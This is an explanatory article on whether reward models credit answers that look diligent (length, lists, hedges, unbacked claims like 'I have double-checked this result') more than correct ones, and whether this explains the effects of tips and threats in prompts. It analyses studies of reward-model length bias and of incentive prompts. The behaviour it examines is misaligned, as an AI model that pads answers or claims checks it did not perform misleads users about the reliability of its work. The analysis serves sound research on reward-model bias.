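# Reward-model preference for visible diligence and the effects of incentive prompts

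## The hypothesis, and what "visible diligence" means

An incentive prompt adds a reward, a threat or a statement of importance to a language model request without changing the task. Researchers and hobbyists began collecting such wordings in 2023. In *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) added single sentences to the end of ordinary task prompts, such as "This is very important to my career". That December, in *Principled Instructions Are All You Need for Questioning LLaMA-1/2, GPT-3.5/4*, Bsharat, Myrzakhan and Shen (2023) published 26 prompting rules, which included adding "I'm going to tip \$xxx for a better solution!" and "You will be penalized". In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested more extreme wordings, including "If you get this wrong, I will kick a puppy!" and an offer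 of a trillion dollars.

The incentive effect is the difference between a model's output on an incentive prompt and its output on the same prompt without the added words. Some incentive prompts fit this definition poorly because they add more than an incentive. Li and colleagues built a few of their sentences around phrases like "take another look", which changes the task by asking for a second check. One prompt from Meincke and colleagues casts the model as someone who needs money for a mother's cancer treatment, but also tells it to finish the task fully and make no extraneous changes. If the output changes, those instructions may be the cause rather than the money. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) tested tips from \$1 to \$1000 and the sentence "I won't tip by the way." That sentence mentions payment without offering it, which helps separate the effect of promising a tip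 from the effect of mentioning one.

Users mostly notice that the answers get fuller. *GPT-4 is Getting Lazier* (eDiscovery Today, 2023) relayed an informal test in which ChatGPT gave longer answers to a coding request when the user offered a larger tip.

One possible explanation for the effects of incentive prompts is the way chatbots are trained. The companies that build them have people compare answers, then train the model towards the answers those people preferred. If raters favour answers that look thorough, and favour them more when the user has said that a lot depends on the answer, training would produce a model whose answers look more thorough after a promise or a threat. On this hypothesis, the offer of a tip is a cue for a style of answer. Much of the interest is in whether answers in that style are also right more often.

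### How raters' choices become a training signal

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing which tokens are likely to come next given the text so far. Training on a very large body of text yields a model that continues text rather than one that answers questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives such a model the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about executive orders, a convention on plant varieties and the Gregorian calendar. A model with further training answers the same prompt in two sentences and stops.

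Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one part of that further training. Developers usually start by training the model on example questions with good answers, which teaches it to answer questions. They then gather preference data and train a reward model on it. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model.

Preference data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which answer a rater preferred. In an early interface from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a rater conversed with a model, saw two possible replies and marked a preference on an eight-point scale. For training, Anthropic kept only which reply won and discarded how strongly the rater preferred it. The rater's reason isn't recorded either. One rater may pick an answer because it is right, another because it is easier to read, and a third because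 it looks like more work, but all three choices produce the same training example. Lambert adds that the winning answer is often incorrect, since it only has to be better than the alternative.

A reward model is a model trained on such pairs to give a prompt and an answer a score. Usually it is itself a language model, with a small added layer that outputs one number. To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

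P(y₁ preferred to y₂ given x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are two answers to it, and r(x, y₁) and r(x, y₂) are the scores the reward model gives those answers. P is the probability that a rater picks y₁. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, P is 0.5. If y₁ scores one point higher, P is about 0.73, and if it scores two points higher, P is about 0.88.

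Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. For each pair, it minimises the loss −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)). This loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, falls to 0.13 when the winner leads by two points, and rises to 2.13 when the loser leads by two. Rewarding any feature that tends to separate winners from losers lowers the total loss. Correctness is such a feature if raters notice it, and so is length if longer answers win more often, because the formula has no term that distinguishes the two.

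The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every answer's score leaves them unchanged. If the sentence "my career depends on this" raised the score of every possible answer by the same amount, it would not change which answer the reward model ranks first. The sentence can matter only if it widens or narrows the score gap between answers to the same prompt.

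In the last stage, the language model being trained is called the policy. It generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty discourages the policy from moving too far from the reference model, the model as it was before this stage, so training balances a high score against closeness to that model. Developers need this kind of penalty because the score is only a proxy for what they want. Lambert describes this kind of training as largely about style and preferences that are hard to quantify, and lists length bias among its known problems.

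To say that a reward model "favours" or "credits" an answer means only that it outputs a higher number for it.

### Four answers to one question

Visible diligence is the set of features that make an answer look careful, whether or not it is correct: length, structure, hedging (wording that weakens a claim or adds caveats) and claims of checking. Correctness is whether the answer is right by a standard that does not depend on its presentation. The two can vary independently, even in answers to a question as small as how many days there are from 14 March to 2 June. The correct answer is 80, with 17 days left in March, 30 in April, 31 in May and 2 in June.

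| | Plain | Elaborate |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 days. | **Step 1: March.** 31 − 14 = 17 days. **Step 2: April and May.** 30 + 31 = 61 days. **Step 3: June.** 2 days. **Answer:** 17 + 61 + 2 = 80 days. I have double-checked this result. |
| Wrong | 79 days. | **Step 1: March.** 31 − 14 = 17 days. **Step 2: April and May.** 30 + 30 = 60 days. **Step 3: June.** 2 days. **Answer:** 17 + 60 + 2 = 79 days. I have double-checked this result. |

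(Counting both end dates would give 81, so 79 is wrong on either convention.)

The two elaborate answers have the same headings, length and closing assurance. A rater can see at a glance whether an answer is elaborate, but checking whether it is correct takes a moment's thought about how many days May has. Over thousands of comparisons, some on far harder questions, raters will sometimes skip that check or be unable to complete it. A rater or reward model that picks the elaborate 79 over the plain 80 has put presentation above correctness. A verifiable reward, which is a training reward based on an automatic check such as comparison with a known answer, would give full marks to both versions of 80 and no marks to either version of 79.

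Preferring the elaborate version may sometimes be reasonable. When both answers are right, a reader may well want the one that shows its working, because the working can be checked. The working has some use even in the elaborate answer of 79, since a reader can see the error in the second step. The sentence "I have double-checked this result" is less useful, because it appears word for word in both the right and the wrong elaborate answers.

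To test whether a reward model scores answers higher for their appearance, researchers have to hold quality fixed and vary the appearance. A preference that persists under those conditions is a reward-model bias. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) attempted this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* by having a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the results to undo the exaggeration, so that both versions in a pair had been rewritten. In the example for structure, a sentence on the benefits of exercise becomes a numbered list of much the same benefits. For length, a ten-word sentence on exercise becomes one of 41 words. For vagueness, a specific claim about visceral fat and diabetes risk is replaced by several general ones ("supports health").

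Holding quality fixed is hard. The 41-word sentence also adds a figure of 30 minutes a day, a mention of cortisol and a "may", so it differs from the short one in content and hedging as well as length. The features in that study also only partly match visible diligence. Length and structure are part of it. Vagueness is related to hedging but distinct from it, since "exercise supports health" is vague but unhedged, while "exercise probably lowers diabetes risk by reducing visceral fat" is hedged but specific. The other two features, jargon and agreement with the user, make an answer look expert or friendly more than careful.

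### When the written steps do some of the work

Written steps can be part of the computation, which is a harder problem for the distinction. Each new token depends on the text before it. A model that opens with "80" has to work out the total from the two dates before it writes anything, while a model that first writes 17, 61 and 2 only has to add those numbers. Lambert reports that language models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems learn to write long chains of reasoning and then score higher on a range of reasoning tests. So a longer answer may be longer because more calculation went into it.

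A model does more computation when it generates more tokens, and a prompt can change how many it generates. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) argues that a language model has no effort to adjust, because each query sets off a fixed computational process whatever the prompt says about pay. That is roughly true of a single token but not of a whole answer.

Writing out more steps does not reliably produce more right answers. Li and colleagues tested the instruction "Let's think step by step" as a comparison. On 24 fairly simple tasks, it lowered the accuracy of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, from 80.75% to 59.72%. On a set of harder tasks, GPT-4's score rose slightly, from 22.69 to 23.99 on a scale where 100 is expert level. Perhaps the automatic scoring of the simple tasks penalised the extra text, but we can't tell from the averages alone.

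Steps written before the result can contribute to it, but an explanation or assurance written afterwards cannot have helped produce it. A check written out in full can expose an error even when it comes after the result, whereas the sentence "I have double-checked this result" contains no calculation that could do so. For example, if the elaborate answer had gone on to note that 14 March is the 73rd day of an ordinary year and 2 June the 153rd, and that 153 − 73 = 80, this second calculation could have exposed an error in the first.

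Even this test is less reliable for models that generate reasoning tokens, which come before the answer and are often hidden from the user. If the model has already worked out the 80 there, the headed steps in the visible answer may be a write-up for the reader. In general, nobody can tell from an answer's length or layout whether the diligence is for show, and correctness has to be measured separately.

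### The five premises

The hypothesis breaks down into five claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Incentive prompts change how answers look.
2. Raters and reward models credit visible diligence beyond correctness.
3. Something ties that credit to mentions of stakes.
4. Training carries the tie into the policy.
5. Appearance changes more than correctness.

The claim about appearance (premise 1) is the easiest to test, because anyone with access to a model can generate answers with and without the added sentence, then count the words, headings, caveats and assurances in each.

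Premise 2 combines a claim about people with a claim about reward models, and one can be true while the other is false. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that the reward models they tested disagreed with the majority of human raters on about 15% of pairs that differed in list structure, but on more than half of pairs that differed in vagueness. The models had more or less reproduced a human preference about lists, but had learned a preference about vagueness that the raters did not share.

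Premise 3 matters most, because without it the hypothesis explains why chatbots are long-winded but not why a tip makes them more so. The stakes interaction is how much more a reward model favours the diligent-looking answer when the prompt mentions stakes. In an invented example using the two right answers about the dates, the elaborate version leads the plain one by 0.5 points on the bare question and by 1.5 points once the user adds that a career depends on it. The stakes interaction is then 1.0, and the predicted share of raters who choose the elaborate version rises from 62% to 82%. The link between stakes and diligence need not come from the reward model, though. People who hear that something matters tend to answer with more care, and a language model could learn that pattern from ordinary human writing before any rater compared two answers.

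Most experiments so far vary either the prompt or the answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues altered the answers and kept the query the same within each pair. Meincke and colleagues and Belotti and colleagues altered the prompt and measured accuracy, without using a reward model. A researcher can detect an interaction between the stakes in the prompt and the diligence visible in the answer only by varying both and comparing the reward model's scores.

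Premise 4, on training, is the hardest for outsiders to test. They would need to compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning, or train a model with and without the suspected preference, but most companies publish neither the intermediate versions nor the preference data.

For premise 5, there is already a fair amount of evidence about correctness. Meincke and colleagues found no reliable average effect of threats or tips on difficult multiple-choice questions. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) reports that fixed emotional openings typically change average accuracy only a little. Belotti and colleagues gave 23 recent models eight kinds of task, from sums to Sudoku. Average accuracy was 68.5% with a neutral prompt, 68.6% when the prompt added "You will earn a bonus of \$0.50 for each correct answer", and 68.1% when it stated that there was no pay. The incentive effect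 in the strict sense, measured against the neutral prompt, is therefore 0.1 percentage points. But premise 5 compares the change in correctness with the change in visible diligence, and these figures cover only correctness. Belotti and colleagues also asked for every answer in an exact format and marked it against a key, which left the models little room to look more diligent even if the bonus would otherwise have made them do so.

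Several of the premises could be false while most of the others remained true. If raters and reward models did not favour visible diligence, premises 3 and 4 would also be false, because there would be no preference to link to stakes or pass on to the policy. Premises 1 and 5, which concern behaviour, could still be true for another reason, most obviously imitation of human writing. If only the premise about stakes were false, training could still make every answer look diligent, with or without a tip. If only the premise about training were false, perhaps because developers had corrected for length or kept the policy close to the reference model, the reward models would still have the bias, but the incentive effect would need another cause.

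Premise 5 logically depends on premise 1, because appearance cannot change more than correctness if it does not change at all. But premises 1 to 4 could all be true even if premise 5 were false. This could happen if incentive prompts made answers longer and also more correct to a similar degree, because the extra steps helped solve the problem. Raters would have rewarded the appearance of care, and training would have produced some actual care as well.

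The behavioural premises are easy to confirm, but confirming them gives the explanation little support. The hypothesis predicts that offering a model a tip will make its answers longer but no more accurate. One would also expect this if the model had simply learned from human text that people write more when money is involved.

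## What mentions of stakes change in the look of an answer

Testing the first premise requires little more than counting words, but the best-known count for tips covers only about twenty answers. On 1 December 2023, a programmer who posts online as thebes (Theia Vogel) published the informal test that eDiscovery Today relayed. According to Windows Central's *ChatGPT will provide more detailed and accurate responses*, she had joked about tipping ChatGPT a couple of days earlier, and someone asked whether a tip would help. She asked the chatbot to code a simple convnet, a type of neural network often used on images, with the PyTorch library, and added one of three statements: that she would not tip, that she would tip \$20 for a perfect solution, or that she would tip \$200 for one.

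Search Engine Journal's *Research Shows That Offering Tips To ChatGPT Improves Responses* describes a test that averaged the length of five answers per condition. Compared with answers to the plain request, answers were 2% shorter when the prompt said there would be no tip, 6% longer when it offered \$20 and 11% longer when it offered \$200. The tester attributed the extra length to added detail. ChatGPT never mentioned the tip until the tester brought it up, and then it declined the money.

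Five answers are too few to separate an 11% difference from chance, because a chatbot's answers to the same request vary in length. If the standard deviation were 15%, two averages of five would differ by 11% or more about a quarter of the time even if the tip had no effect. The order of the results is slightly more persuasive. Someone who believed tips work would predict that length rises from no tip to the plain request to \$20 to \$200, and chance alone would produce that order once in 24 times. But the test used only one request, which leaves plenty of room for extra explanation around the code.

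Larger studies of tipping followed quickly, but they mostly measured something other than the length of answers. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* took the idea for its tip wordings from thebes's post, and its experiments began the day the post appeared. It scored the answers that a program could extract from each output, so any added explanation would not have counted. Belotti and colleagues recorded how many tokens each run used, but their published chart of token use covers only the neutral prompt. They have released their data, so it may be possible to check without new queries whether the 50-cent bonus lengthened the output.

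### Tips when the length is fixed

In February 2024, a blogger tested incentives on a task where a longer answer would be worse. The blogger asked GPT-3.5 for stories that combined AI, Taylor Swift, McDonald's and beach volleyball. Without a limit, the stories averaged 1,834 characters. The blogger then demanded exactly 200 characters and tried 18 incentives, including tips, fines, world peace, a proud mother and death.

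A fixed target of 200 characters separates two effects that were confounded in the PyTorch test. The stories should run further past 200 characters if a tip only makes the model write more, and come closer to 200 if it makes the model follow instructions more closely. The blogger measured the mean squared error, the average squared distance from the target. A story of 250 characters adds 2,500 to the total and one of 300 adds 10,000, so large overshoots dominate the score.

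Offers of \$500 and \$100,000 lowered the error, but an offer of \$1,000 made the average story much longer. A threat of death worked much better in capital letters than in ordinary type. For most incentives, a statistical test could not distinguish the story lengths from those of stories written without an incentive. A few passed the usual 5% threshold, but with 18 incentives about one should pass by chance, and the blogger called the evidence inconclusive.

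The wording of the incentives makes even the apparent successes hard to interpret. Each incentive depended on the model providing "a response which follows all constraints", so each one also reminded the model of the length limit. No condition included the reminder without a reward or threat. If the stories did get closer to 200 characters, the reminder alone might explain the change.

### Threats, praise and anger

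A threat does not always make text longer. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), five models acted as agents over many rounds. In each round, they wrote a short block of text that summarized events, described the audience's reaction and assessed a meme. When the prompt made the agent's survival depend on its performance, the length of these blocks did not change detectably (p = 0.295, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the threat had no effect). The largest change for any one model was 33 characters.

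The agents explicitly acknowledged risks less under the threat. Mentioning risks helps make an answer look careful, so the threat seems to have reduced visible diligence without shortening the text. This is evidence against a general rule that higher stakes bring more caveats. It may not extend to a user who threatens a chatbot over a wrong answer, though, since an agent trying to survive might gain by ignoring a risk. The fixed three-part format also allowed length to vary less than an open question would.

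The best experiment on praise and anger comes from Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026), in *How Human Is AI?* They had people use GPT-4o to write a public statement of about 400 words for a toy company facing health complaints about a product. Each participant then asked for improvements twice, either neutrally or while expressing praise, anger or blame. Four raters judged how much the statement had improved, from 1 (no improvement) to 5 (substantial improvement).

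| Tone of the requests | Average rated improvement | p, compared with neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.84 | |
| Praise | 3.70 | 0.007 |
| Anger | 3.53 | 0.036 |
| Blame | 3.32 | 0.257 |

Praise and anger both scored significantly higher than the neutral tone. Blame did not, but that is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that blaming ChatGPT failed to improve its answers. Blame averaged 0.48 points above neutral and only 0.38 below praise, and the paper reports no test of blame against praise. All three emotional tones averaged higher than neutral, so emotion in general may raise scores.

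The difference may also come from something else in the messages. The participants wrote their own requests, and someone who scolds a draft is likely to mention what is wrong with it, while someone who praises it may point to what the model should keep. Bernays and colleagues controlled for the length of the requests, but that does not rule out this explanation. An experiment that added the same sentence of praise to identical requests would rule it out.

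Answer length did not differ detectably between the four tones (p = 0.119), and the researchers infer that the ratings reflected more than length. This counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, that emotional prompts earn better ratings by producing longer answers. However, participants in every condition had asked for about 400 words, which would have kept the lengths similar anyway. The paper does not report how many caveats, headings or promises of corrective action the statements contained, and any of these could make a company's apology look more diligent.

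Other results on wording are mixed. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found that adding emotional context from the user significantly increased intensifying language (words that strengthen a claim) in 42 of 49 combinations of emotion and model. If stakes had the same effect as emotion, we would expect a worried user to get firmer wording, but the hypothesis usually predicts more hedging. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) found more hedging and longer hidden reasoning with a prompt that stressed caution, but stressing caution comes close to asking for hedges.

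### Consequences in the question itself

When a person asks whether to leave a violent partner, the high stakes are part of the task rather than an added incentive, and a careful answer may simply be the right one. Results on such questions therefore can't be carried over to a coding request that ends with "my career depends on this", although both could involve the same features inside the model.

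Cahyono and Subramanian (2025), in *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?*, looked for such a feature in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They ran 50 high-stakes and 50 low-stakes prompts through it and recorded its activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text, at one of the middle layers. Then they subtracted one average from the other:

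v = mean(h | high stakes) − mean(h | low stakes)

Here h is the list of activations for one prompt, and v is the direction in which the two groups differ on average. While the model answered a new question, the researchers replaced h with h + αv, where the strength α was 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5. They also subtracted v from the activations on high-stakes questions.

The researchers report that adding v to trivial questions made the answers more hesitant, with more disclaimers and words like "carefully". Subtracting it from serious questions made the answers more direct, and both changes grew with α. If this is right, something in the model links high stakes to cautious wording, roughly as premise 1 requires. The experiment can't show whether the link came from ordinary human text or from reinforcement learning, because they used only the finished model.

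The published examples make the result look shakier. In one, the user asks whether a 20-minute walk or some stretching would be better. The unmodified model's answer, that it depends on the user's goals, is already a hedge. With v added, the model's answer is to think about long-term finances before buying a laptop. In the example where v is subtracted, the prompt is about leaving a stable job to become an artist, but even the unmodified answer is about an abusive relationship.

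One possible reason for the laptop is that v captures topic as well as stakes. The researchers drew their prompts from a set of questions about break-ups, careers, children, moving abroad and investments. If the high-stakes half contained more questions about money, the subtraction would capture that topic too. Cahyono and Subramanian describe their work as early, and illustrate the change in wording with examples instead of counting it across a test set. A stronger test would compare prompts on the same topic that differ only in stakes, then count the caveats in answers that stay on the question.

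The same paper also suggests that a scenario's ambiguity can matter more than its seriousness. Within each topic, the researchers ranked scenarios from those in which a person would be most likely to act, such as physical abuse by a partner, to those in which they would be least likely to. The models asked more clarifying questions about scenarios lower in the ranking (rank correlation 0.75). Asking questions looks careful, but the models asked fewer in some of the most serious cases, perhaps because the right advice was clearer.

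In *CONTEXTADAPT*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026) report the largest study of stakes within a question. They wrote scenarios in medicine, law, finance and national security that test honesty, autonomy or confidentiality. Each scenario had a low-stakes and a high-stakes version, designed so that the professional rule required the same action in both. Twelve models answered each scenario ten times, and a panel of three language models judged whether the recommended action matched the rule. A match scored 1, a hedged or partial match 0.5 and a mismatch 0.

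Pooled over all models, the score was 83.4% at low stakes and 93.7% at high stakes, but the effect was uneven. Across the 144 combinations of twelve models, four professions and three values, the median difference was close to zero. The score rose by more than 20 points with the stakes in 38 combinations, which account for most of the average gain. It fell by more than 20 points in 5 combinations and changed by at most 20 points in the other 101.

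Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi suggest that greater severity makes the models more inclined to disclose medical information, which helps when disclosure is the right action and hurts when it isn't. When a doctor had left out information with serious consequences, Llama 3.1 70B recommended the required disclosure every time. When the consequences were minor, it did so 8.8% of the time, although the duty to disclose was the same. In the medical confidentiality scenarios, where the rule was to keep the secret at both levels, ten of the twelve models did worse at high stakes, and Gemma 3 27B's score fell from 92.5% to 30.0%.

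These results are good evidence that mentioning consequences can change what some models recommend on some questions. They are not evidence about visible diligence, because a one-line answer and a page of headed sections score the same if they recommend the same action. The stakes were also facts of the case, whereas a tip doesn't change what a doctor owes a patient, so these results give no reason to expect a 10-point gain from offering one.

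### What a rated gain can show

Much of the case for incentive prompts rests on people judging the results to be better. Bsharat and colleagues tested each of 26 prompting rules on 20 questions. They generated one answer to each question with the rule and one without, and human evaluators compared the two. The percentage increase in response quality, which they called "boosting", averaged 57.7% across the rules for GPT-4. From one of the paper's charts, Search Engine Journal read an increase of 45% for offering a tip and 5% for leaving out polite phrases.

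The 45% comes from a small number of judgements. Bsharat and colleagues say that one particularly high-scoring rule improved every question it was applied to, which suggests that "boosting" is the share of questions that got a better answer. If so, evaluators preferred the answer to the prompt offering a tip on 9 of 20 questions, and the answer to the prompt without polite phrases on 1. The paper doesn't mention hiding from the evaluators which prompt produced which answer, but it acknowledges that different evaluators might have reached different results.

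One of the paper's examples shows how the look of an answer can be mistaken for its quality. The plain prompt is a request for GPT-4 to explain climate change in one short paragraph, and the improved prompt adds a request for an unbiased account with differing viewpoints. The first answer is 61 words long and the second is 113. Much of the added text is qualification, including a sentence on the view that human influence might be less significant than believed. The paper presents this as a case of boosting, but a reader who wanted a short, accurate paragraph could reasonably prefer the first answer.

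That prompt changed the task, so the example doesn't show an incentive effect, but it does show the kind of difference that evaluators may have rewarded. *The Good, The Bad, and Why* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) has a similar problem with emotional prompts. In that study, 106 people rated answers to 30 open-ended questions, and emotional prompts raised ratings for performance by 15% and for truthfulness and responsibility by 9% each. In an earlier paper by Li and colleagues, also with 106 participants, the average gain was 10.9%. Truthfulness ratings measure how truthful an answer seems to the rater, so a confident claim of checking could raise them without making the answer more truthful.

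The difficulty is circular. If the hypothesis is right, raters will give higher scores to answers from incentive prompts whether or not those answers are better. In a simple form:

rated gain = real gain + b × (change in visible diligence)

Here b is the credit raters give for each unit of visible diligence when quality is held fixed. Suppose offering a tip raises ratings by 0.5 points on a five-point scale. If raters would give 0.5 points for the added headings and caveats alone, quality has not changed. If they would give 0.8 points, quality has fallen by 0.3 points, and if they would give nothing, the whole gain comes from better quality. The change in rating is not enough to distinguish these cases because it combines two unknowns, the change in quality and the credit for visible diligence.

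Replacing people with a language model does not solve the problem, since the model may have its own b. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that how often a reward model picks the right answer can depend on that answer's length. The blogger who tested exact lengths also had GPT-4 write news articles under 100 combinations of incentives, then used GPT-4 to judge whether each article needed editing. The scores showed no pattern, and one of the best went to an article written with no incentive. This is weak evidence because there was only one article per combination, but it suggests that model judges do not always score answers higher when the prompt includes an incentive.

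Model judges can also disagree about whether there is an effect. In one group of national security scenarios in *CONTEXTADAPT*, the panel's verdicts gave a gap of 78.3 points between high and low stakes. When the researchers used only the verdicts of GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the three judges, the scores were nearly the same, at 75.0% and 75.6%. The overall gap varied much less, staying between 9.2 and 11.3 points whichever judge they used. These judges compared each answer with a written rule, which limits how far appearance could sway them. Appearance could have more influence on a judge asked only which answer is better.

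The incentive can also affect the rater. Someone who has just read that a career depends on the answer may value caveats more, so b could be larger for exactly the answers under test. Raters should therefore see only the original question, without the added words. Bernays and colleagues kept their raters unaware of the assigned tone, but the paper also mentions research assistants who checked whether participants had expressed the right emotion. If those assistants were also the raters, they had read the praise and the anger.

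This matters less for some tasks. A toy company's public statement about a problem is meant to make readers feel that the company takes it seriously, so the statement has improved if readers feel that more strongly. A higher rating would be much weaker evidence of improvement in a dosage calculation or a proof. Even there, it could support one part of the hypothesis, that an incentive prompt moves answers towards what raters like. To find out whether the answers are better in any other respect, a researcher needs either a standard that ignores presentation or an independent estimate of how much presentation affects the ratings.

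## How strongly raters and reward models favour length and structure

The size of b, the credit raters give for visible diligence, depends partly on how people judge work they can't check. Raters who can't assess the content can still estimate how much work went into it and treat that as a sign of quality. Psychologists call this shortcut the effort heuristic and had studied it long before people began rating chatbot answers.

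Kruger, Wirtz, Van Boven and Altermatt (2004) asked people to judge a poem, paintings, and medieval arms and armour, and varied how much effort seemed to have gone into each. The encyclopedia article *Effort heuristic* treats the results as evidence that people sometimes use effort to estimate quality. *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited* (Ziano, Yeung and colleagues, 2023) repeated the first two experiments. According to the entry *The effort heuristic* in an online atlas of replications, the effect appeared again for the paintings but not for the poem, and a revised second attempt with the poem gave mixed results.

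The heuristic also seems to depend on what people have in mind when they judge. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, exposed people to the idea that good art takes effort or the idea that it takes talent, and found that this affected whether they inferred quality from effort. Reading that a career depends on the answer might likewise make a rater think that serious questions deserve hard work. That is one way premise 3 could be true, but it is a guess based on judgements of art.

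In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) tested how a machine's displays of effort affect people's ratings of a service. They had 266 people search for the same flights on a simulated travel website, which gave everyone the same results. Some people got the results immediately. The others waited between 10 and 60 seconds and saw a progress bar, either alone or with a running list of the sites being searched and the fares found. People who saw the list rated the service at an average of 5.36 out of 7, compared with 4.96 for those who saw only the bar, a difference of about half a standard deviation.

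In a second experiment, 118 participants each used two sites, one instant and one slow, that returned identical flights, and then chose which they preferred. When the slow site displayed its list, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a minute. When it displayed only the bar, those shares were 42% and 23%.

This preference can be reasonable, since a list of searches is some evidence that the search was thorough. Buell and Norton report, though, that a third experiment distinguished the effect of apparent labour from the effect of extra information. They also cite earlier work suggesting that people judge a service by how long it takes when the result is hard to evaluate, as a proof is for a rater who can't follow it. Unlike the website's list, which disappears once the flights arrive, the extra text in a padded answer stays, and someone has to read it. These experiments make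 it plausible that raters credit signs of effort, but they don't show how much padding a rater will tolerate.

### Scores that rise with length

By 2023, researchers had noticed a similar pattern in reward models. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained a reward model on Anthropic's public preference data and used it to score 4,000 outputs from a language model that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning. Longer outputs tended to score higher, which the researchers suspected was partly due to annotators' own preference for longer text.

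To reduce the length bias, the researchers trained two reward models together. They added random noise to the smaller model's input to blur the meaning of the text, so that it would learn little besides length. The larger model could then learn whatever else explained the raters' choices. After training, they used only the larger model, whose scores varied less with length.

However, a correlation across 4,000 outputs can't separate bias from good judgement. The longer outputs may have contained more of what users asked for. Some prompts also call for longer answers, and a reward model could generally give higher scores to answers to those prompts. That kind of correlation wouldn't train the policy to write more, because only score differences between answers to the same prompt matter.

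### Rewriting one feature at a time

A better test compares two answers to the same question that differ in little except length. Bharadwaj and colleagues built such pairs with the double rewriting described earlier. For length, structure and jargon, they used 100 one-sentence questions from users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. GPT-4o wrote and rewrote the answers, and for the length pairs the researchers told it to change only the length. For vagueness, they used 100 questions about research on language processing, where a specific answer is clearly better.

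Four reward models scored each pair, and three people judged it by majority vote. The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in only 33.7%. The reward models preferred the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, and people in 20.9%. The reward models preferred the vaguer version about 61% of the time, far more often than people did. The two groups matched only on structure, where both preferred the list about nine times in ten. Averaged over all five features in the study, including agreement with the user, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs.

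The human raters liked lists but disliked padding, which is evidence against the simple view that raters reward anything that looks like work. However, these raters were unusually well placed to notice padding, because they saw the padded and trimmed versions of one answer side by side and had to write a detailed justification for their choice. A rater who compares two unrelated answers to a hard question is much less likely to notice that a paragraph adds nothing.

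The judgements about length were also noisy. Excluding ties and split votes leaves 89 pairs. Judging by the published agreement score, all three raters made the same choice on only 14 of these, fewer than the 22 or so expected by chance. The verdict on any one pair therefore means little, although the overall preference for the shorter version (59 pairs to 30) is too large to be chance. Agreement was much higher for vagueness, but those three raters had co-written the paper and knew what it was testing.

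The appendix lists a prompt for each rewrite, but the one for removing structure asks GPT-4o to remove flattery. This is probably a copying error. If the researchers had used that prompt, both versions in a pair could have been lists, and it's hard to see why people would then have preferred one of them nine times in ten.

Language models used as judges had similar problems. Bharadwaj and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet choose between the versions, and the models' choices differed most from people's on length and vagueness. So if offering a tip in the prompt makes a response longer, these judges could rate it as better where a person would see padding.

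### Where the preference comes from, and how far training removes it

All four reward models were trained on the same public preference dataset, so Bharadwaj and colleagues checked it for the same preferences. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer was a list, the list won 65.5% of the time. When only one answer contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. They argue that reward models turn slight imbalances like these into much stronger preferences.

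That account fits lists and jargon better than length. The paper describes the correlation between length and human choices as largely the same in the training sample as in the rewritten pairs, where people leaned towards the shorter answer. If so, the reward models came to favour longer answers from data in which the preferred answers weren't generally longer. The paper doesn't explain how, but length may have been correlated with some other feature that raters liked.

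To weaken these preferences, the researchers added counterfactual examples to the training data. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, asked GPT-4o to add it to the losing answer, and trained the reward models to keep preferring the original winner. With enough of these examples (1,000 for length), the models should no longer score answers higher for padding or jargon.

| Feature | Change in how often reward models picked the exaggerated version | Change in disagreement with people |
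|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 points | −22.7 points |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 |

The training worked well for vagueness and jargon. For length, the rate at which reward models preferred the longer version fell from 60.1% to about 45%, much closer to the human rate, but their choices on individual pairs hardly matched people's any more often. The 95% confidence interval for the change in disagreement runs from a fall of 17.8 points to a rise of 11.0. Because people picked the shorter version about twice as often as the longer one, even randomly switching 15% of choices from long to short would have reduced disagreement by about 5 points. The training reduced the reward models' preference for length, but there is no sign that it improved their ability to distinguish worthwhile length from padding.

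The method may be partly responsible, because the researchers added features only to losing answers. The new examples therefore never included a lengthened answer that deserved to win. Average scores on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models pick the better answer, stayed about the same, which suggests that the training did little general damage.

### Right and wrong answers to maths problems

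A preference for the fuller of two correct answers may be fair, but it becomes a problem when detail can make up for being wrong. In the example of the days between two dates, suppose a reward model gives the plain correct answer of 80 a score of 2.0 and the elaborate 80 a score of 2.5. If the elaborate but wrong answer of 79 scores 1.0, detail affects only the ranking of equally correct answers. If it scores 2.2, it beats the plain 80, and training on those scores would favour an elaborate wrong answer over a short correct one. Researchers need questions with known answers to tell these cases apart.

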